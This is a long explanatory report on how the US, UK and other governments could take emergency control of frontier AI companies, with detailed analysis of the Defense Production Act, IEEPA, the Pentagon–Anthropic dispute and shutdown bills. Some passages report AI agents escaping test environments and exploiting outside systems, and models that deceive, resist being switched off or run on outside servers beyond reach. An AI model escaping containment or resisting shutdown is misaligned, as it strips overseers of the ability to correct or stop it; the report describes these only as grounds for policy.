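# Emergency government control of AI: how war, financial collapse or mass job loss could trigger it

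## What is emergency government control of AI, and what can a crisis change?

Emergency government control of artificial intelligence (AI) is government direction of AI companies, models or computing power that goes beyond ordinary regulation and that officials justify by citing a crisis. For example, a government might order one company to stop training a model immediately, or to serve the armed forces before its paying customers. A safety rule that always applies to every developer is ordinary regulation. The crises most likely to prompt emergency control are a major war, a financial collapse and a rapid loss of jobs to automation.

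In 2026, members of the US Congress and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed emergency shutdown powers in response to incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. The governor's office reported dozens of incidents in which agents escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

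Many people call all of this nationalisation. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review) points out that the word can obscure as much as it explains. Ownership is only one form of control, and a government can acquire it without an emergency. By April 2026, the US government had become the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel, according to *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). An order to halt training, by contrast, would take away the most important decision an AI company makes without changing who owns the company.

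### Why control is conceivable

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a figure of roughly five such companies. Legislators tend to set the threshold in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, according to Tom's Hardware (*Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*).

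Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Compute is bulky, expensive and fixed in place, and it uses a lot of electricity. The weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the owner's copy intact.

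A government that wanted to direct the frontier of AI would need to reach only a handful of company boards and a limited number of very large buildings. Few technologies of comparable importance can be controlled through so few points. This advantage applies only to the newest and largest models, however, and only while the weights stay in the developer's hands. It is also easier to take control of the machinery than of the people. jhallard (2026), who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier company, warns in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that such companies are "not steel foundries": a state can commandeer a foundry and expect steel, but a research organisation may stop working well under orders.

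### The measures, from mild to drastic

The mildest measure is a demand for information. Ordinary regulation already requires much of this. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and has the state's Office of Emergency Services collect reports of critical safety incidents, according to the entry *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and to hand over the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In a crisis, the main change would be that demands became faster and more targeted. For example, the government could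 demand the logs and test results of one named model by the next morning.

The next form of control is the priority order, which moves a government contract to the front of a company's queue. In a war, the Pentagon might require a developer to run its models for military intelligence first and make commercial users wait. The company keeps its property and gets paid, but it can no longer choose its customer. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence. An official might hope to use such an order to override a refusal like the one in the War Department's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of AI.

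A government can go further and allocate compute, deciding which projects get chips at all. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a scenario in which a president uses the DPA to claim the available computing resources for a government project. Other companies could then no longer train frontier models, so they would be effectively banned from doing so without any change of ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

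A government can get the same result openly by halting training runs. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating and has set its rules and review processes, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company can also pause voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in late 2026 that the company would delay training its next frontier model while it strengthened its safety measures, as IBTimes UK reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Both kinds of pause have the same effect on how chips are used, but Anthropic can end its own delay whenever it likes, and the delay does not bind its competitors.

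Custody of model weights means the state holds the weights or decides who may use them. If a new model could break into power grids, officials might move every copy to a guarded government site and license each use. The risk of theft is part of the case for custody. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that keeping weights from a determined foreign state may be impossible without government help. However, custody fails if even one copy has already got out, and it achieves little for a government that lacks the compute to run the models.

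Conservatorship and ownership put the company itself in government hands. In a conservatorship, the government temporarily manages a failing company, which remains a legal entity, as the United States did with the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. If an AI developer whose models run inside hospitals and banks went bankrupt, a government-appointed manager could keep its data centres running. Ownership can be partial, and the government may want a stake for reasons other than control. In the summer of 2026, Sanders proposed a government stake in AI companies that would pay Americans $1,000 a year.

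Shutdown takes a working model out of use. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. A developer that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. California's proposal is similar, though "kill switch" is a misleading name for it. The state would expect companies to work with cloud providers to prepare procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* ("California moves to take the AI off switch from the companies"), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The article adds that California's own report describes a model already running on independent outside servers as hard to disable.

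This order of severity is rough, because breadth and duration matter as much as the type of measure. Switching off one faulty model for an afternoon intrudes less than allocating all the country's compute for five years.

### Mobilising and restraining

Governments might use these measures for opposite purposes. Mobilising control is meant to get more AI, or to get it for the state, while restraining control is meant to slow, limit or stop AI development or use. A priority order for the military is mobilising and a shutdown is restraining, but most of the measures in between can serve either purpose. An official who allocates compute can give it to a weapons programme or withhold it from everyone. A government that takes custody of a dangerous model's weights can keep them locked away or give its army sole use of them.

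One programme can both mobilise AI development and restrain it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. That is mobilising control on the largest scale. Hastings-Woodhouse takes such a project as given and asks how to make it safer. She proposes, among other things, risk thresholds beyond which work must stop, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or the leadership could call. Because the project would exist to move fast, it is fair to doubt whether anyone would use these measures while a rival seemed close behind. She also asks the project's leaders to keep open the option of abandoning the race.

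People who agree that "the government should take control of AI" may want opposite things, so even if a majority supports control in general, there may be no majority for any particular measure.

### Legal and political feasibility

A measure is legally feasible if it has a legal basis and would probably survive in court. It is politically feasible if the people who must order, fund, vote for or tolerate it would do so. A crisis can change one kind of feasibility without changing the other.

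In November 2026, California Governor Newsom's administration recommended that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. Developers could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. But the recommendations are not binding, and California has no such shutdown power today, as UA.News noted in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that by 26 November Newsom's staff had drafted a bill, which he hoped to see passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

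In September 2026, amid alarm over the rogue agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety plans that revived parts of an AI safety bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His legal powers had not grown in between, and he could have signed the original bill into law when the legislature passed it. He had become more willing to act, most likely because of the incidents.

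jhallard argues that the exact text of the DPA matters little, because a sufficiently motivated state can rewrite statutes, invoke emergency powers or take property it considers critical to defence. That is probably right over several years but much less certain over weeks, since courts stay open during emergencies. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalls that the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely. The governor wanted to keep that power but lost it while the COVID-19 pandemic was still going on.

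### Three meanings of "emergency"

In everyday speech, an emergency is any situation that seems to call for urgent action, and anyone can announce one. Sanders told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI is a national emergency. His statement changed no law because only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

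A formal declaration is a legal act by an official whom a statute names, and it mainly gives that official access to powers set out in other laws. Under the National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976, the president must specify which other statutes he intends to use, and those statutes set out what he may do. State laws work in a similar way but are often broader. Many state emergency laws, the Cato Institute notes, define a disaster so broadly that almost any "man-made" threat to life or property qualifies, and once a governor has declared one, many let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Legislators wrote those laws with floods, fires and enemy attack in mind, but nothing obvious would stop a governor from trying to use one against a data centre.

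The third thing is the statute that grants the power, which may not require an emergency declaration. A president can use the Defense Production Act to put defence orders first without declaring an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would tie its duties to listed incidents, including unintended conduct by a model that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.

Officials can also pressure AI companies without an emergency in any of these senses. The Information reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed in October 2026 to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. The administration had imposed such controls on one leading developer earlier that year. The Cato Institute saw little or no justification for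 them, as it wrote in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

Critics of government control most distrust the everyday use of the word "emergency". Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. The pattern is real enough, but it doesn't show whether a particular alarm is false. It is still a good reason to ask anyone who says "emergency" which statute they have in mind and what evidence would satisfy it.

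### The triggers, and two ways in which they differ

War, financial collapse and mass job loss put different demands on a government, and much depends on whether AI is a cause of the crisis or an asset. AI is a cause when the technology or its industry produced the harm. It is an asset when the crisis came from somewhere else and the government wants to use AI, protect it or keep it from an enemy. In most wars AI would be an asset, which favours mobilising control. In mass job loss from automation, AI is the cause by definition. Restraint seems the natural response, though a government could also leave the machines running and share the proceeds, as Sanders's proposed payments show.

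The AI industry could cause a financial collapse if investors lost faith in AI companies and the losses spread to the companies' lenders. If the crash began in government debt instead, AI companies short of cash would be assets in need of rescue. Halting training would not repair either crash, since even the first would be caused by borrowing rather than by the models.

These crises also differ in pace. A war or market panic can arrive within days, so officials must rely on existing laws. Job losses would probably build up over months or years, giving a legislature time to write a law suited to the problem and weakening any claim that there was no time to consult it. A slow crisis also has no obvious starting date, so a president who declared an emergency over unemployment would have to explain why they did so then rather than a month earlier.

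The shutdown proposals of 2026 mostly address AI systems that escape control or cause a disaster by themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act lists incidents in which models malfunction, deceive or resist being switched off. Ten million layoffs caused by models working as intended would probably not count, and neither would an invasion or a bank run. In those crises, the government would have to rely on older laws, most of which Congress passed before frontier developers existed.

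## What can a US president already order AI companies to do in peacetime?

In September 2026, President Trump said that the Defense Production Act (DPA) and existing national security laws already let the federal government rein in threats from AI. But Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported experts' warning that nobody has tested such tools on frontier models. Congress wrote the DPA in very broad terms, and courts have had little chance to define the limits of its harsher powers because presidents have rarely used them on unwilling companies.

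Congress wrote the act with seven titles as the United States armed for the Korean War, but let four of them lapse in the 1950s, including one that allowed the president to requisition property. The surviving titles cover orders to industry (Title I), funding (Title III) and various administrative matters, including information gathering (Title VII). None of them expressly lets a president take over an AI company or confiscate its model weights.

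### Orders to industry (Title I)

Officials mostly use Title I for priority orders. The Pentagon regularly places them, including for software (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Such an order could make a developer serve the armed forces first. It could also make a cloud provider give the Pentagon chips that a private customer had booked for a training run, which would delay the run even if the order never mentioned AI development. The act protects the supplier from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract.

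A company can reject some of these orders. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. It can also refuse an order for a product that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This last exemption could matter a good deal for AI, because developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. However, the Commerce Department can override all of these exemptions.

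Title I also lets the president require any capable company to accept a contract. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since.

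Allocation is the power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) that comes closest to letting a president stop AI development. Commerce Department regulations provide for directives that require a company to stop making an item or to divert its facilities to a different purpose. A president could try to use such a directive to move a cloud provider's chips to a military project, or to keep them from being used for a particular training run.

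An order to supply chips to the armed forces is easier to defend than an order to leave them idle. Before the president uses Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that meeting defence needs by other means would seriously disrupt the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A president who wants advanced chips for the armed forces could plausibly make both findings. One who wants the chips to stand idle would struggle, because the danger he fears comes from the AI model, not from a shortage. His best reply would be that the act's definition of national defence, which Congress has widened well beyond the military, includes protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids.

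Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously.

### Funding (Title III)

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production needed for national defence. He could help pay for a data centre reserved for military work, or promise to buy a developer's services for several years. He must first determine that certain conditions in the act are met, and Congress must supply the money. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, most of it for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

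Developers don't have to take this money, but one that needs it badly might accept conditions the president could not impose by order, such as guaranteeing the government a share of its compute in a crisis.

### Information and voluntary agreements (Title VII)

Under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, officials can demand reports, inspect a company's records and property, and take testimony. They normally use these powers to find weak points in defence supply chains. President Biden applied them to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to report large training runs, safety test results, who held their model weights and how they protected them. Companies with very large computing clusters, including cloud providers, had to report the clusters' location and computing power. No court had ruled on these duties before Trump revoked the order.

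Rozenshtein thinks that Biden's order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA does not reach AI at all, but the act may still not support every demand for information. Anthropic held back its model Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration then considered, in the spring of 2026, a system in which developers would give the government first access to models with strong hacking abilities. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that the president could not use the DPA to make such a review compulsory. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of the act, and conclude that forced disclosure of a model does not fit neatly anywhere in it. They recommend voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two or three weeks before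 release.

Biden's order avoided part of this objection because it asked developers for information about their models, not for the models themselves. A demand for the logs of one named model would be even easier to defend if officials could tie it to a specific defence programme. A permanent requirement that every developer submit its models for approval would look much more like licensing, which Title VII does not mention.

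Title VII also lets companies make voluntary agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law. In June 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump used this provision to bring munitions makers together to deal with supply problems, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Competitors who agree to delay their products normally risk an antitrust case, so frontier developers that wanted to slow down together could ask for similar protection. The president would have to find that the agreement served national defence, and he could not force a company to join.

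### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The second attempt to use the DPA on AI was far more aggressive than Biden's. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited certain uses of its model Claude, including mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept. Officials warned that if it refused, they might invoke the DPA or designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Associated Press reported. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

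Rozenshtein points out that the Pentagon might have been demanding the existing model without the contract's restrictions, or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain tasks.

The arguments over the contract are fairly even. The government could say that Claude would be the same product, with the same weights, sold on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions on which a company provides a service. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude. It could also cite the regulation that protects a supplier's regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can set that protection aside, and the Pentagon would press it to do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the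 allocation power's very broad wording favours the government, which seems right on the text alone.

A demand that a company retrain a model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker notes that some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and that it did not. The government could reply that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

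The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in the courts' powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the FBI's request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it claimed. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which expressly allows compulsion. But Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told AP that no government had ever used the DPA to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

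No court had to decide whether the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. On the Thursday before the deadline, the Pentagon's spokesman repeated the threat to end the partnership and label the company a supply chain risk, but did not mention the DPA. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two statutes to bar Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain. Courts have since disagreed about the ban.

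A federal judge in California ruled in August that the action was unlawful under the first of these, a section of the military code. That section requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and the judge found none. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers at a federal agency, and that Anthropic once objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The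 dissenting judge read the 2018 act as requiring malicious intent too.

The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed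 pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon refused to buy from Anthropic; it did not compel the company to sell. Courts usually give the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers, so the D.C. Circuit's deference might not extend to an order under Title I. Officials who would rather not defend such an order in court can still benefit from threatening one. Baker observed that potential authority is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein notes that by late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Anthropic was isolated.

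### When the DPA expires

Most of the DPA, including the power to give orders under Title I, is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Congress has recently renewed it for only months at a time. The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026.

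The DPA's current end date comes from a stopgap funding law, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to the White House notice *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the date from 30 September to 11 December. *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), in the trade newspaper The Trucker, lists defence production among the programmes that the final law extended. In late October, the law firm Holland & Knight wrote in Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) that Congress might well pass another short extension of expiring programmes into early 2027.

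If Congress misses the deadline, the president will lose the power to demand priority, allocate resources and compel companies to accept contracts. The provisions on voluntary agreements and on protection from damages would survive because they have no end date. Congress could restore the lapsed powers quickly, but in 2025 it took about six weeks. If a crisis came during a gap like that, the president would lack his main domestic tool. This is a realistic possibility, since officials reportedly discussed using the act during the Nvidia crisis of November 2026.

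A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but as of August the Senate had no matching bill. The bill would also limit the use of Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. In a dispute over AI, the president would usually have to declare a national emergency before using Title I, which he does not have to do today.

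### What an emergency declaration adds

A president can easily declare a national emergency, because the National Emergencies Act does not define one and the president needs nobody's consent. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto that, so in practice ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

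The powers that an emergency declaration unlocks in other statutes tend to be narrow. One lets the president make large loans under Title III of the DPA without notifying Congress first. Another allows military construction that Congress has not authorised, and Trump used it in 2019 to build part of a wall on the Mexican border. A president might also use it to build a data centre on a military base, but it would not help him control a private one. Some communications powers apply to private networks, but the strongest require a war or the threat of war.

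The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president much more power. Once he has declared an emergency under it, he can investigate, block, regulate or prohibit a very wide range of transactions. Sanctions on foreign governments and companies mostly rest on this law. When the statute behind US export controls expired in 2001, President Bush used IEEPA to keep the controls going, and his successors did the same until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018.

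IEEPA could not replace the DPA in the same way, because it deals with foreign threats. The president must declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States, and the transactions he controls must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An order to stop a Chinese company from training a model on rented American chips would meet both requirements, but an order to stop an American developer from training its own model in Texas, on its own chips, would meet neither.

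Biden's 2023 order followed this division. It used the DPA to require reports from domestic developers, and IEEPA to have the Commerce Department propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models.

A determined administration might argue that it can review American models under IEEPA because nearly every frontier developer has foreign shareholders, customers or suppliers, and so there is always a foreign interest. It might add that foreign spies are trying to steal the weights. Ball and Frazier discuss this idea in only a sentence or two, and think courts would probably reject such a stretched reading. IEEPA also bars the president from restricting the import or export of information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok.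 Whether model weights count as informational materials is an open question.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of IEEPA on 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* it held by six votes to three that the law does not authorise tariffs. The administration had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the wording could not support a power to tax imports from any country, at any rate and for any length of time.

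Rozenshtein attributes the result to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that it has given the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A court could use either approach to decide whether the DPA's allocation clause lets the president halt AI development, and the president would have trouble under both, because Congress has never clearly addressed the matter.

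The ruling concerned taxation, a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and left alone the powers that IEEPA spells out, such as blocking and prohibiting transactions. The justices decided only what the statute allowed once the president had declared an emergency, not whether a real one existed. An IEEPA order cutting off a foreign customer from American compute is therefore about as legally secure as it was before. Unlike IEEPA, the DPA explicitly authorises the president to direct domestic industry, so a court could more easily accept a demanding order under it, especially one that resembled the rationing of the 1950s.

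### Could the president halt a training run?

Presidents sometimes claim they can act in an emergency without a statute. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with the country at war in Korea and a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the nation's steel mills. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three.

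Courts now mostly use the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in that case. Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events as much as on legal theory. Presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and he can then win only if the Constitution gives him a power over the matter that Congress cannot take away.

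Suppose the intelligence agencies tell the president that a model in training may soon be able to disable power grids, and he orders the developer to stop training it that night. A court would first look for authorisation from Congress. The government would cite the DPA's allocation power and the directives that can stop production. The developer would argue that Congress meant that power to direct scarce goods towards defence, and that this order would leave the chips idle. If the judge accepted the government's reading, the president would be in the strongest position Jackson described, and the developer would have to rely on its constitutional rights. If a foreign government controlled the training run, the president could use IEEPA and would probably win.

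If the judge found no authorisation, the judge would next ask whether Congress had merely been silent. As of late 2026, it largely has been. Congress has not forbidden the president to stop a training run, and it has enacted none of the bills its members have introduced to allow a shutdown or a pause. Courts are generally reluctant to treat a bill that has not passed as a decision by Congress against what the bill proposed. When Congress has been silent, the facts would matter a great deal. A judge might let the order stand for a few days if there was strong evidence of an imminent attack on the grid. If the halt was indefinite and based on a general fear of advanced AI, the judge would have plenty of time to ask why the president had not gone to Congress.

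The last step is to look for signs that Congress has refused the power. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided against it in 1947. Congress could put a president in a similar position over AI. If it passed H.R. 7688, a president who then used Title I without declaring an emergency would be defying a limit Congress had just set. If it created a shutdown procedure with evidence requirements and judicial review, a president could not safely bypass it.

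A lapse of the DPA on 11 December would be harder to classify. The president could say that Congress had run out of time, not rejected the powers. The developer would say that Congress set an end date so that the powers would end. The president's argument would be more convincing a week after the lapse than a year after.

On this analysis, the legal case for ordering a halt to a purely domestic training run is weak today but not hopeless. The order would probably still take effect at first. Bullock expects that a company facing a formal Defense Production Act order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. An official who needs only a short pause might get it even if the government later loses.

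### Compensation and free speech

Even an order that Congress has authorised must comply with the Constitution's protections of individual rights. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This requirement seldom blocks an order, because the owner usually sues for money afterwards, but it can make one expensive.

Two disputes from the Second World War suggest when the government must compensate a company for an emergency order. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so their workers would move to mines that produced more useful metals. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them. In 1943 the government took control of a coal mine to prevent a strike, and in *United States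 v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Court made it pay compensation. A temporary halt to training resembles the gold mine closures, so a developer would probably bear its own losses. If officials took over a data centre and ran it, the government would probably owe compensation.

The government would probably also have to pay compensation if it took custody of model weights. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and a developer's unpublished weights are among its most valuable secrets. Pricing them would be difficult because companies rarely sell the weights of their best models. Money might also be a poor remedy. A court can lift a halt on training, but it cannot easily make weights secret again once several agencies have copied them.

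The strength of a free-speech objection depends largely on what the government demands. Scholars disagree about whether a company's choices in training a model are editorial decisions. If they are, forcing the company to remove the model's refusals would compel it to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle extends. A priority order would raise little free-speech concern, because it changes which customers are served first without changing the model's answers. Even when an order does affect speech, a national security reason may be enough to justify it. In January 2025 the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. However, that law had passed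 Congress with large majorities, and an order from a president acting alone would lack that backing.

Companies have had more success arguing that the government is punishing them for their opinions. The California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute that judge's conclusions, but it rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim in the case before it. A developer would have the best chance of proving retaliation if the president singled it out soon after a public dispute, and a much weaker claim if the same order applied to every company training a model above a certain size.

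## What emergency powers do the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have?

In an emergency, British ministers can write new law themselves, which a US president cannot do. The EU has weaker emergency powers but a stronger everyday power over AI models. Chinese officials have wide emergency powers but often don't need them. Britain and the EU would also find it harder than the US government would to control the most capable models they use, because those models come from American companies and often run on computers abroad.

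### The United Kingdom's emergency law

The main British power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Under the Act, an emergency can be a war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security, or an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment. The Act's list of harms to human welfare includes loss of life, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. Ministers can use Part 2 only if the threat extends to at least a whole region.

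An AI system that disabled a region's power grid would easily qualify, as would a banking failure that left people unable to withdraw cash or pay for food. A crash in the share prices of AI companies would probably not qualify by itself, because investors would lose wealth but people could still withdraw their money. Unemployment is not on the list. Ministers could argue that mass layoffs may cause homelessness, but that argument would not be very convincing while the benefits system was still paying people's rent.

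Ministers must also show that the emergency has happened or is about to happen, that new regulations are necessary and urgent, and that existing law would be too slow or too weak. Under Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, whoever makes the regulations must then declare that they are appropriate and proportionate to the emergency and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

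Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can ban specified activities, override other laws and confiscate property with or without compensation. As worded, these powers could let a minister close a data centre, stop a training run or take custody of model weights held in Britain. The regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act.

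The regulations also expire quickly. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament can amend or cancel them, and even if approved they end after 30 days. Ministers can make new ones, but a five-year programme to allocate compute would need about sixty sets of regulations, each with its own vote.

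No government is known to have used Part 2. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and on the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week.

### British proposals to switch off AI

In 2026, some British legislators tried to add a shutdown power specifically for AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and extends them to large data centres. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would have let a minister switch off a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would have given them as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High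 Court.

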